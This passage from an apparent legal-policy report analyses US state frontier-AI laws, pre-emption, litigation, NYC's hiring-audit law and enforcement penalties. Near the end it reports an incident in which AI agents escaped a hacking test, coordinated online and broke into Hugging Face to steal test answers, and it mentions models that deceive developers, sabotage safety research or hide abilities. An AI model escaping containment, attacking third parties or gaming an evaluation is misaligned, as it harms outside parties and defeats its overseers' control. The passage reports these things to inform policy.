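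Democrats can refuse to pass a weak national law that overrides state laws, and Trump can veto a strict one, which would then need two-thirds of both chambers to become law. A deal would probably have to combine real federal duties with some pre-emption, as both 2026 drafts did. Meanwhile, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect days before the new Congress meets, and each month that developers comply with them will weaken the argument that they are unworkable.

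Many state officials oppose that trade. On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026), they warned that recent incidents showed that unchecked AI development could threaten the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. They asked Congress to regulate immediately, so that companies develop AI at an "intentional pace" with safety and transparency built in. They also asked it not to pre-empt state regulation, and to give state attorneys general full authority to enforce the federal rules.

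The attorneys general thus agree with the White House that the country needs a national law, but they want it to set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas the White House wants to bar states from going further. They have an institutional interest in their proposal because it would add to their powers. But it also has the practical advantage that any state could still take a violator to court if a future administration chose not to enforce a federal AI law.

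### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026 over the state's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. The company made four main arguments in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026):

- The act violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because it would force xAI to change the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to fit the state's views.
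- It violates the Commerce Clause, because it protects Colorado residents wherever they are and so regulates AI development in other states.
- It is too vague. Terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" leave companies guessing, and leave the attorney general to decide what the law means.
- It denies equal protection, because it bans discrimination in general but exempts discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past injustice.

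The Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law on 24 April. Axios reported in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) that this was the department's first intervention against a state AI law. The department relied only on equal protection. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) objected to the law's exemption for diversity and to its requirement that companies prevent unintentional differences between groups. It argued in its complaint that companies would have to take race and sex into account when adjusting their systems to even out the results.

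Arguing equal protection had a procedural benefit for the United States. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives it an automatic right to join an equal protection case if the U.S. attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. But the argument about unintentional differences would reach well beyond AI, since federal employment law has restricted some practices with unequal effects for decades. A court might strike down the diversity exemption without accepting that argument.

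Enforcement stopped on 27 April because the parties agreed to stop it. The magistrate judge granted their request without deciding whether the act was constitutional. Under the order, Weiser can't investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continued. xAI has not yet filed the motion and must do so within 28 days after Weiser adopts his final rules.

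The order also covers any replacement that Colorado enacted in the same legislative session, including SB 26-189. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that Weiser had scheduled a hearing on the proposed rules for 26 October. If he adopts them on 1 January 2027, xAI has until 29 January to file. If the court then rules on 1 April, Weiser could not act on violations up to 15 April, even though companies' duties under the new act begin on 1 January. Businesses that ignored the notice requirement during that period would face no state penalty unless the court changed its order.

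As of 16 November 2026, the docket showed no ruling on any of xAI's claims. The case may now be harder for xAI to win because SB 26-189 dropped the duty and the definition that the company attacked, and it excludes developers that don't offer their models for decisions such as hiring. xAI told the court that recruiters can use Grok to screen résumés, but if the company doesn't offer Grok for that purpose, it may have trouble showing that the new act applies to it.

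xAI has done no better elsewhere. It sued Minnesota in July over the ban on fake nude images, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The court refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge didn't consider whether the law violated the First Amendment, and xAI appealed. None of these rulings settles what states may do, but so far neither xAI nor the federal government has persuaded a court to hold any of the challenged AI laws unconstitutional.

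### SB 53 and the Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred that states may not unduly obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law. This doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly prevents protectionism, such as a state taxing its neighbours' goods more heavily than its own.

Critics of state AI laws rely on a broader version, arguing that California can't in practice set the rules for a model that a company trains in Texas and sells everywhere. The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Californians import nearly all their pork, so farmers in other states bore most of the cost. But the Court rejected the farmers' challenge, and all nine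 justices agreed that a state law isn't automatically invalid because it affects business elsewhere.

SB 53 looks less vulnerable than the pork law to the claim that it protects local companies from outsiders. It applies the same duties to developers inside and outside California, and several of the leading developers have their headquarters in the state.

A challenger could still invoke the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which xAI also cites against Colorado. The test allows a court to strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The justices in the pork case disagreed about how to apply the test, but six accepted that it remains valid. SB 53's burden is mainly the documents and reports it requires from a few very large companies, and its claimed benefit is a lower risk of mass casualties. A judge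 who doubted that publishing safety frameworks prevents disasters might give that benefit little weight, but would still have to find the burden clearly excessive to strike down the law.

The argument is weaker because the frontier laws don't currently impose conflicting duties. California's law is probably most open to challenge where it requires reports on models used only inside a company, since a developer could run such a model entirely in another state. But a developer that sells other models to Californians would struggle to argue that it had no connection with the state.

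### SB 53 and compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. Companies must still disclose many facts, such as food ingredients and drug side effects. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can generally require a business to give factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. But courts may apply strict scrutiny to a law that compels a company to express opinions on a disputed subject. The state must then show that it has a compelling reason and has restricted speech no more than necessary, and it rarely succeeds.

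*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how a transparency law can fail. California required large social media companies to report to the attorney general how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, held that X would probably win its challenge to this requirement. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made the company reveal its views on politically charged questions, such as what counts as hate speech. The court's objection did not extend to the simpler duty to publish terms of service, which X had not challenged on the same basis.

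This argument is stronger against some of SB 53's duties than others. Developers must disclose a model's release date and supported languages, which are plain facts about a product. Critical safety incident reports are also mostly factual, and the state keeps them confidential. The ban on misleading statements is fairly safe because the First Amendment gives little protection to false commercial claims, and SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

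The safety framework is the most vulnerable. A developer must publish how it judges whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and people disagree sharply about how likely that is. A developer that believes the danger is imaginary could object that California is forcing it to join a debate on the state's terms. It could cite another Ninth Circuit decision from August 2024, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which held that California probably could not make online businesses write assessments of how their services might expose children to harmful content. The framework is also partly a policy on what a chatbot may say, since any help a chatbot gave with a biological weapon would consist of words.

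California has good answers to a First Amendment challenge. Under SB 53, a developer reports on the dangers of its own product and chooses its own risk thresholds. The law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, which are far less political than hate speech. If a court applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would count as a compelling interest. It would be harder for California to show that it needed to make developers publish their frameworks rather than submit them confidentially. The state could reply that outside researchers can spot weaknesses that a small state office would miss.

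The closest test so far involves a different California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused to block it on 5 March 2026 because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown that it would probably win. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, and the ruling could matter for SB 53. Even if the state wins, the ruling would only partly support SB 53, because a summary of data is closer to plain fact than an account of catastrophic risk.

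SB 53's requirements for reports and product information will probably survive a challenge, and its safety framework requirement has a reasonable but less certain chance. If the courts struck down the framework requirement, the duty to follow the frameworks would go too, and that duty is the main way the law affects how developers behave. The ruling would not automatically apply to New York's or Illinois's laws, because the Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind the federal courts there. Developers might then have to publish frameworks under those two states' laws but not California's until the Supreme Court settled the matter.

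## State bans on city and county AI rules

Congress has not overridden state AI laws, but California, Illinois and Texas each included a clause in their AI acts that overrides local rules. New York's RAISE Act has no such clause. The California and Illinois clauses concern frontier AI, which no city appears to have tried to regulate. The Texas clause covers almost any local rule on how people use AI.

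### Three ways to override a city

A local rule can lose out to state law in three ways:

- The legislature bars local rules on a subject in express words.
- The legislature regulates a subject so thoroughly that a court concludes it meant to occupy the whole field. Local rules on that subject then fall, even if a company could easily obey both sets.
- The local rule directly conflicts with state law, for instance by requiring something that the state forbids.

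Home rule mostly affects how readily a court will infer the second.

Illinois courts have very little room to infer that a state law overrides local rules. The state constitution gives home rule to every municipality with more than 25,000 people, and to smaller ones whose voters choose it. These municipalities can regulate alongside the state unless the legislature specifically limits them or declares the state's power exclusive. Legislators who want to stop Chicago from regulating AI therefore have to say so in the statute, because a detailed state law alone doesn't override the city's rules.

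California's constitution lets cities and counties make local rules that don't conflict with general state law. Courts there treat a local rule as conflicting if it enters a field that the state has fully occupied, expressly or by implication. Cities with their own charters get more protection for "municipal affairs", such as how they spend their money.

Texas cities with more than 5,000 people can adopt a home-rule charter. Courts expect the legislature to be unmistakably clear when it takes a power away from home-rule cities, and it often is. A 2023 statute bars local rules in whole fields covered by several state codes, including the business code that now contains HB 149, unless another statute authorises them.

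New York's courts also infer pre-emption. Because the RAISE Act has no express clause, their approach determines how far cities there can go.

### The clauses compared

| | Local rules the act overrides | Effect on existing local rules |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Rules "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" and their management of catastrophic risk | Overrides those adopted since 1 January 2025 |
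| Illinois (SB 315) | Any home-rule regulation of "artificial intelligence frontier models" | Overrides all of them from 1 January 2027 |
| Texas (HB 149) | Any rule "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems" | Overrides all of them since 1 January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | No clause | None, unless a court infers pre-emption |

California's clause, section 5(f) of the act, is the narrowest. It blocks a local rule only if the rule targets frontier developers, concerns catastrophic risk and dates from 2025 or later. The word "specifically" in the clause protects ordinary local laws, such as a fire code that happens to apply to a developer's offices. The clause also covers rules made by local agencies, so a city can't avoid it by acting through a department instead of its council. SB 53 has a savings clause that keeps duties under "other law" in place, but a court would almost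 certainly let the more specific clause on local rules prevail.

The cut-off date falls nearly nine months before Newsom signed the act, so cities could not avoid the clause by passing an ordinance while the bill was pending. The clause would not have covered an ordinance from 2024, although a developer could still have argued that the ordinance conflicted with the act.

Legislators added SB 53's pre-emption of local rules late, after the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) had approved the bill 10–0. The committee's analysis of 11 September 2025 lists the pre-emption among later amendments that addressed opponents' concerns, but doesn't identify who asked for it. The industry letter reprinted in the analysis, from the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, raises other objections. Anthropic's letter of support mentions a patchwork of state rules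 but not city rules.

The committee's analysis names no local ordinance that the clause would displace. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, would have been the obvious place for one. So the clause guarded against ordinances that cities or counties might have passed later, and the bill's supporters gave up little by agreeing to it.

Illinois's clause is wider because it isn't confined to catastrophic risk. Section 35 of the Illinois General Assembly's act makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State", so it would probably also block a Chicago ordinance on what frontier models may tell children. The section cites Article VII, section 6(h) of the state constitution, which allows the legislature to declare a power exclusive to the state.

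The computing-power threshold also weakens Illinois's clause, which is meant to keep cities from regulating the most advanced AI. The clause doesn't stop Chicago from regulating a leading model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fall into that group. California's position is less clear, because section 5(f) doesn't specify whether it uses SB 53's main definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only frontier models, or the broader one in the employee protections.

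The Texas clause is far broader than either. The Texas Legislature defined an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, including predictions, recommendations and decisions. That covers a chatbot, a tool that ranks résumés and arguably a spam filter. The clause overrides any ordinance, resolution or other local regulation on the use of these systems. Its main limit is the word "use". Other parts of HB 149 refer separately to developing, deploying and using AI, so a city could argue that it may still regulate development. But that argument may fail because courts must interpret the act broadly to promote its purposes.

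### Implied pre-emption in New York

The RAISE Act text from the New York State Senate (2026) has no provision on local law. A developer seeking to overturn a New York City ordinance on frontier models would have to show that the ordinance directly conflicts with the act or persuade a court that the legislature meant only the state to regulate the subject.

The best guide is *Glen Oaks Vil. Owners, Inc. v City of New York* (2025), a unanimous decision by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. In May 2019, the city required large buildings to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. The state passed its own climate act two months later, and building owners argued that the state alone could now regulate those emissions.

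The court rejected the argument. A legislature can show that it intends to occupy a field through a declaration of policy or a comprehensive and detailed regulatory scheme, but passing a law on the same subject isn't enough. The climate act encouraged other jurisdictions to adopt complementary measures, and its savings clause kept local laws in force. Cities also had a long history of regulating air pollution.

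A frontier developer would have a stronger case than the building owners had:

- The climate act set broad goals and left the actual emissions limits to later regulations. The RAISE Act already contains detailed duties, deadlines and penalties.
- The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", which suggests that it wanted uniformity.
- The RAISE Act's savings clause preserves duties under "other law" but, unlike the climate act's, doesn't mention local law.
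- Cities have no history of regulating catastrophic risks from AI.

The city would have good counterarguments. New York's legislators copied most of California's act but not its clause on local rules. In *Glen Oaks*, the court gave weight to the lack of any statement that the state law would replace local efforts. The findings also state that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care, and a local safety rule would serve that goal.

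The developer would have to show more than that the city's rule was stricter. The court explained in a footnote that extra local restrictions become a problem under this doctrine only after a judge has decided that the state meant to occupy the field. A city safety test would so have a reasonable chance of surviving. An ordinance that required the same disclosures as the state, but on different forms and deadlines, would be more vulnerable because it would undermine the standardisation the legislature wanted.

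### The sentence that Illinois deleted

For one day, the draft of Illinois's section 35 contained a second restriction. On 19 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed a complete rewrite of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). One sentence in it would have barred home-rule cities from regulating "disclosures related to the use of artificial intelligence in commercial communications with consumers". On 20 May, she filed another *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which only deleted that sentence, without explanation.

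The removed sentence would have applied to a shop's customer-service chatbot or a restaurant's automated phone line, whatever model ran them, so it had little to do with catastrophic risk. Its removal matters because a home-rule city in Illinois can act without the legislature's permission unless the state specifically bans it from doing so. SB 315 doesn't stop Chicago from requiring businesses to tell customers when they are talking to AI or to label AI-written advertisements.

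The deletion doesn't help towns without home rule, which still need authority from the legislature. Home-rule cities must draft carefully because the rest of section 35 remains. An ordinance requiring disclosure that a frontier model is AI might count as regulating frontier models. A city would be safer placing the disclosure duty on every business that uses AI to communicate with customers, regardless of the model.

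### Four ordinances in four states

The clauses are easier to compare when applied to particular rules. Imagine a city council considering these four:

1. Developers must pass an independent safety test before offering a frontier model in the city.
2. Employers must have their hiring software audited for bias.
3. Landlords may not use software that recommends rents based on competitors' private data.
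4. Any company that sells AI to the city government must supply independent test results as a term of the contract.

The table shows whether the city could probably adopt each one.

| | California | Illinois | New York | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety test | No | No | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Hiring audit | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on rent-setting software | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
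| Test results in city contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes, if relevant to the purchase | Probably, contract by contract |

The California and Illinois clauses clearly bar a city from requiring the safety test. In Texas, the city would argue that it was regulating how companies develop AI, while the developer would argue that the rule controlled which models people in the city could use. If the developer won, no government in Texas would require the test or anything like it, because the state has no frontier AI law.

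Neither frontier clause affects the hiring audit, because the audit duty applies to employers and biased hiring isn't a catastrophic risk. The bigger obstacle in California may be the state's employment discrimination law, which reserves much of the regulation of job discrimination to the state. In Texas, HB 149 overrides the ordinance. A rejected applicant there would have to rely on the state's ban on deliberate discrimination and on older civil rights laws.

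San Francisco banned this kind of rent-setting software in 2024, and SB 53 doesn't override the ban. In Illinois, landlords might challenge a similar ban under a state law against local rent control, though banning software doesn't cap rents. New York State adopted its own ban in 2025, so a city version would add little. A Texas city might do better to prohibit landlords from sharing confidential rent data, without mentioning software. That rule would fall outside the wording of HB 149, but the 2023 statute might still block it.

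Cities have the most freedom when they act as customers. A city that asks for test results before it buys a model isn't regulating the developer, because the developer can decline the terms and sell to someone else. But the condition should relate to the product. In 2006 New York's highest court held that state competitive-bidding law overrode a New York City rule requiring contractors to give employees' domestic partners the same benefits as spouses. In Texas, the pre-emption clause covers resolutions as well as ordinances, so a council resolution that set AI terms for every purchase would be riskier than negotiating the same terms in each contract.

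Contract terms also work only if a city knows what its departments are using. In a review covered by City & State (2026), the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, described New York City as relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A spokesperson for the city's technology office responded that its March report had documented a record number of tools.

### New York City's Local Law 144

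The hiring audit already exists in New York City. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021 and began to apply in July 2023, is the best-studied city rule on AI. As described in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates or assess staff for promotion must:

- hire an independent auditor to test the tool for bias every year;
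- publish a summary of the results on its website;
- tell candidates that it uses the tool, what the tool assesses, and that they can request an alternative process or an accommodation.

The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit centres on an "impact ratio", which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity but need not cover age, so it could easily miss the bias against the 58-year-old applicant in the earlier example.

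Many employers can also avoid the law because, under the city's rules, it applies only if they rely solely on the tool's output, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule human judgement. It doesn't cover an employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as several other factors. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), which cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months. That number is small for a city of more than eight million people, but it doesn't prove that employers broke the law, because outsiders can't easily tell which companies the law covers.

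Even the published audits may reveal little. For tools that score candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them, the city compares the share of each group that scores above the median. A technical paper, *Local Law 144* (2023), argues that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, if half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1, even if men take all ten of the top places that lead to an interview.

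The rules also leave many decisions to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore examine the same tool and reach different results. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) identified further problems with data reliability and with which demographic groups the tests include. They work for a company that sells audit software, but published their findings partly to help other cities and states write better laws.

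The city's enforcement was weaker still. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which was responsible for enforcement, mostly waited for complaints. When auditors called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. According to DLA Piper, the department had not consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations. The department has since agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

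### Should cities make their own AI rules?

New York City's record with Local Law 144 gives little reason to trust local expertise on AI. The city has a bigger budget than most states, yet its officials apparently missed most of the problems in 32 documents. A smaller city is unlikely to do better at judging whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon.

But states don't always have more expertise than local governments. Colorado's legislature funded less than half of one full-time job to enforce its new AI act. New York's comptroller found in 2025 that the state had no effective framework for its own agencies' use of AI, City & State reported. The expertise argument is therefore much stronger for frontier models, which few officials at any level can assess, than for hiring software.

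The case for uniform rules also depends on what is being regulated. California has more than 480 cities and 58 counties. If only a dozen of them required incident reports, a developer that now sends one report to the state would have to send thirteen. Frontier models are also used far beyond any one city. If a developer followed the strictest city's rules for all its customers, that city's council would in effect set policy for the whole country.

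Hiring and housing are different because the job or the apartment is in the city. An employer can audit the tool it uses for jobs in New York without changing how it hires in Ohio. A national employer would still face extra costs if 50 cities adopted different audits, but a state could reduce those costs without banning local rules by setting a standard audit method and letting cities decide whether to require it.

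Legislatures can also learn more from local experiments with these everyday uses. The problems with Local Law 144 affected only one city, and they showed that a legislature shouldn't let employers decide whether they are covered, or rely on complaints from applicants who may not know that software rejected them. Legislatures would learn less from a city experiment with frontier rules because, like state experiments with such rules, it would lack a comparison group.

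Finally, a local law gives residents somewhere besides the state to seek redress, and a state ban on local rules removes that option. A rejected applicant in New York City can complain to a city agency even if state officials have other priorities, although, judging by the test calls, she may have to be persistent.

California's clause takes little away from cities. None of them seems to have used the power it removes, and they are badly placed to judge the risk, which state law already addresses. Illinois's clause goes further than it needs to by also blocking local frontier-model rules unrelated to catastrophe. The Texas clause is the hardest to defend. It stops cities from requiring bias audits or AI disclosures from local businesses, although the state itself requires no bias audits and requires disclosures from few private businesses outside health care.

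## Enforcement by the attorney general alone

In California and Illinois, only the state attorney general may sue for the frontier laws' main civil penalties. New York's act doesn't use the word "only", but it gives that power to nobody else and creates no private right of action. How well the laws work therefore depends on how well one official in each state can detect violations and win cases.

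### What the attorney general can punish

Under the California Legislature's text, a large frontier developer faces a penalty if it:

- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, or produces one that falls short of the act's requirements;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
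- fails to follow its own safety framework.

New York punishes the same four acts. The Illinois General Assembly added a fifth, failing to have the annual audit.

Punishing companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that committed to 20 named tests before every release would break the law if it ran only 19. If it had committed only to assessing relevant risks by suitable methods, it could run five tests, and the attorney general would struggle to show that it had broken its framework.

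The laws limit this incentive a little, because a framework must address every required topic and a developer must publicly justify any weakening. But the developer has 30 days to do so, and the statutes don't specify which version binds it in the meantime, so a company might loosen a promise, release a model, and publish the change afterwards.

### How a case would run

A developer might promise in its framework that outside experts will try to defeat every new model's safeguards before release, then release a model without having them test it.

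Before the attorney general can act, someone has to notice that a developer hasn't followed its framework. An honest transparency report would reveal this to anyone who compared it with the framework. If the report hid it, the attorney general would probably need a tip from an insider. In California, employees who work on these risks can go straight to the attorney general, including through the state's whistleblower hotline. In Illinois, starting in 2028, the auditor should catch the omission.

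Incident reports reach the attorney general less directly. An early version of SB 53 put the attorney general in charge of incident reporting, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final act, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which may, but doesn't have to, pass incident reports to "appropriate state agencies". The act has no comparable provision for summaries of risks from internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. In New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services must at least consider forwarding both incident reports and risk summaries. Illinois avoids this problem for incidents by requiring developers to report them to the attorney general as well.

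The attorney general can then subpoena documents. If the company resists or sends heavily redacted copies, the attorney general may have to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, which takes time.

At trial, the attorney general must show that three things are more likely true than not: the company is a large frontier developer, the model is a frontier model, and the company didn't do what it promised in its framework. The second could be hard to prove for a model near the computing-power threshold, because the company holds the training records. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt or that the company meant to break its promise. The good-faith defence covers only misleading statements, so a developer that honestly misread its own framework has still violated the law. But the court might impose a smaller penalty, since the amount depends on how severe the violation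 was.

SB 53 sets no deadline for suing, but under section 340 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, the state generally has one year to sue for a statutory penalty, which is a short time for a technical investigation.

If the attorney general wins, the statutes provide for a fine. None of the three penalty sections mentions an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The omission is notable in SB 53 because the act expressly lets employees seek an injunction when a developer retaliates against them. Under the penalty section alone, a judge could fine the developer in this example but couldn't make it withdraw the model or bring in the experts.

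The attorney general would need to add a claim under an older law to get such an order. California's Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions against unlawful business practices, and a violation of SB 53 would probably qualify, since the act leaves existing remedies in place. The attorneys general of New York and Illinois have similar powers over fraud in business. A settlement could also include conditions that a court couldn't impose under the frontier law.

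### The penalties and how to count them

| Violation | Earlier proposed maximum | Maximum now |
|---|---|---|
| California, each violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| New York, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| New York, each later violation | $30 million | $3 million |
| Illinois, first violation | – | $1 million |
| Illinois, each later violation | – | $3 million |
| Missing or false disclosure statement, New York and Illinois | – | $1,000 a day |

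When California's legislators cut the maximum penalty, they also limited some kinds of "critical safety incident" to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Illinois adopted New York's reduced penalties.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, except that the state agency can impose the daily fine after notice and a hearing. A company that never filed a disclosure statement would owe $365,000 after a year, plus any unpaid fees.

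All the other amounts depend on what counts as one violation, and none of the three statutes defines it. Suppose a developer promised three tests for every model, skipped all of them for two models, and then stated on its website that it had followed its framework. If each state's court treated all of this as one violation, the company would owe at most $1 million per state, or $3 million in total. If the courts instead counted each of the six skipped tests and the false statement separately, the maximum would be $7 million in California and $19 million in each of the other two states, or $45 million in total.

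That higher figure is correct only if New York and Illinois courts would treat the second violation in a single lawsuit as a "subsequent" one. If "subsequent" covers only violations after an earlier judgment, the total falls to $21 million.

California courts have sometimes counted violations broadly under other laws. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the court counted individual communications, which brought the total to more than 240,000 violations. An AI developer makes far fewer statements about catastrophic risk, and much of the conduct that the frontier laws punish happens once per model.

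A late document will probably count as one violation, however late it is. Legislators in New York and Illinois set a daily penalty for missing disclosure statements, which suggests that they didn't intend one for other violations.

### Whether the fines deter

A fine deters a company by itself only if:

*chance of being penalised × fine > gain from the violation*

The fine is tiny relative to the largest developers' revenue. Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). At that rate, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue, and the $45 million in the example above is less than six hours' worth. For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 17 hours' worth.

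The gain from breaking a safety promise can be much larger than the expected fine. If skipping a promised test let Anthropic release a model a week early, and the model raised that week's revenue by 1%, the company would gain about $13 million. With a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected fine is $100,000. Even if the $1 million fine were certain, it would not cancel the gain, and neither would the $10 million fine in California's earlier draft. At one-in-ten odds, the fine would have to exceed $130 million to do so.

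These figures are illustrative, but safety work can be expensive. OpenAI said that stronger security for training and testing its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Fines deter violations better when anyone can check whether a developer has complied. If a transparency report costs $200,000 to write and the state is almost certain to notice a missing one, a $1 million fine is enough. But a developer that expected its first Illinois audit to cost $2 million could save money by skipping it and paying the fine, though probably only once, because the maximum fine then rises to $3 million.

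A real company would also weigh harms that the formula leaves out. A lawsuit can damage its reputation with customers and recruits, take up its executives' time, and force it to hand over embarrassing internal documents. Business and government customers may have contracts that let them cancel if the company breaks the law. People who say its model injured them could use the findings in their own suits. For a leading developer, these harms could easily outweigh the fine.

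But most of them arise only if the violation is discovered, so they also depend on the chance of detection. Unless the increase were enormous, raising the maximum penalty would do little to deter a company from skipping a test that nobody outside it knows about. The European Union's AI Act instead ties fines to company size. Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% would be about $2 billion.

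### The record under SB 53

By early December 2026, no suit, settlement or penalty for violating California's SB 53 had become public. Two episodes at OpenAI show how the law has worked in its first year.

The first began in February, when OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to classify its models. A watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the framework required extra safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. The dispute, described by Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, turned on how to read the framework:

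- OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came together with "long-range autonomy", meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report released with the model.
- OpenAI also said that the model hadn't shown such autonomy. It had no definitive test for this and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts.
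- The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't rule out autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks unaided. If the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.
- Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, wrote that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It has announced no action on the complaint since. If the one-year limit applies, the office has until early February 2027 to sue for a penalty over the release.

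The Midas Project's complaint is plausible, but the attorney general might well lose a case based on it. A court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant and then whether the model had an ability that nobody can measure reliably. An ambiguous framework therefore protects the company that wrote it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

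The second episode did far more visible damage. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. OpenAI learned of the escape and the attack only after Hugging Face detected the break-in.

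In the state's view, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been physically injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The breach better fits the one kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that it was "far from clear" whether the breach triggered reporting under any of the three state laws. One difficulty is the exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception. As KQED pointed out, OpenAI had told the models to hack but hadn't told them to leave the test environment. The attorney general could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't cover the escape, but he would also have to show deception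 and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August OpenAI asked California to add duties to SB 53, including a duty to monitor models during training and testing. This would cover the stage at which the July attack began. One AI executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the duty could also burden newer competitors if California extended it to them.

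### Cases under older laws

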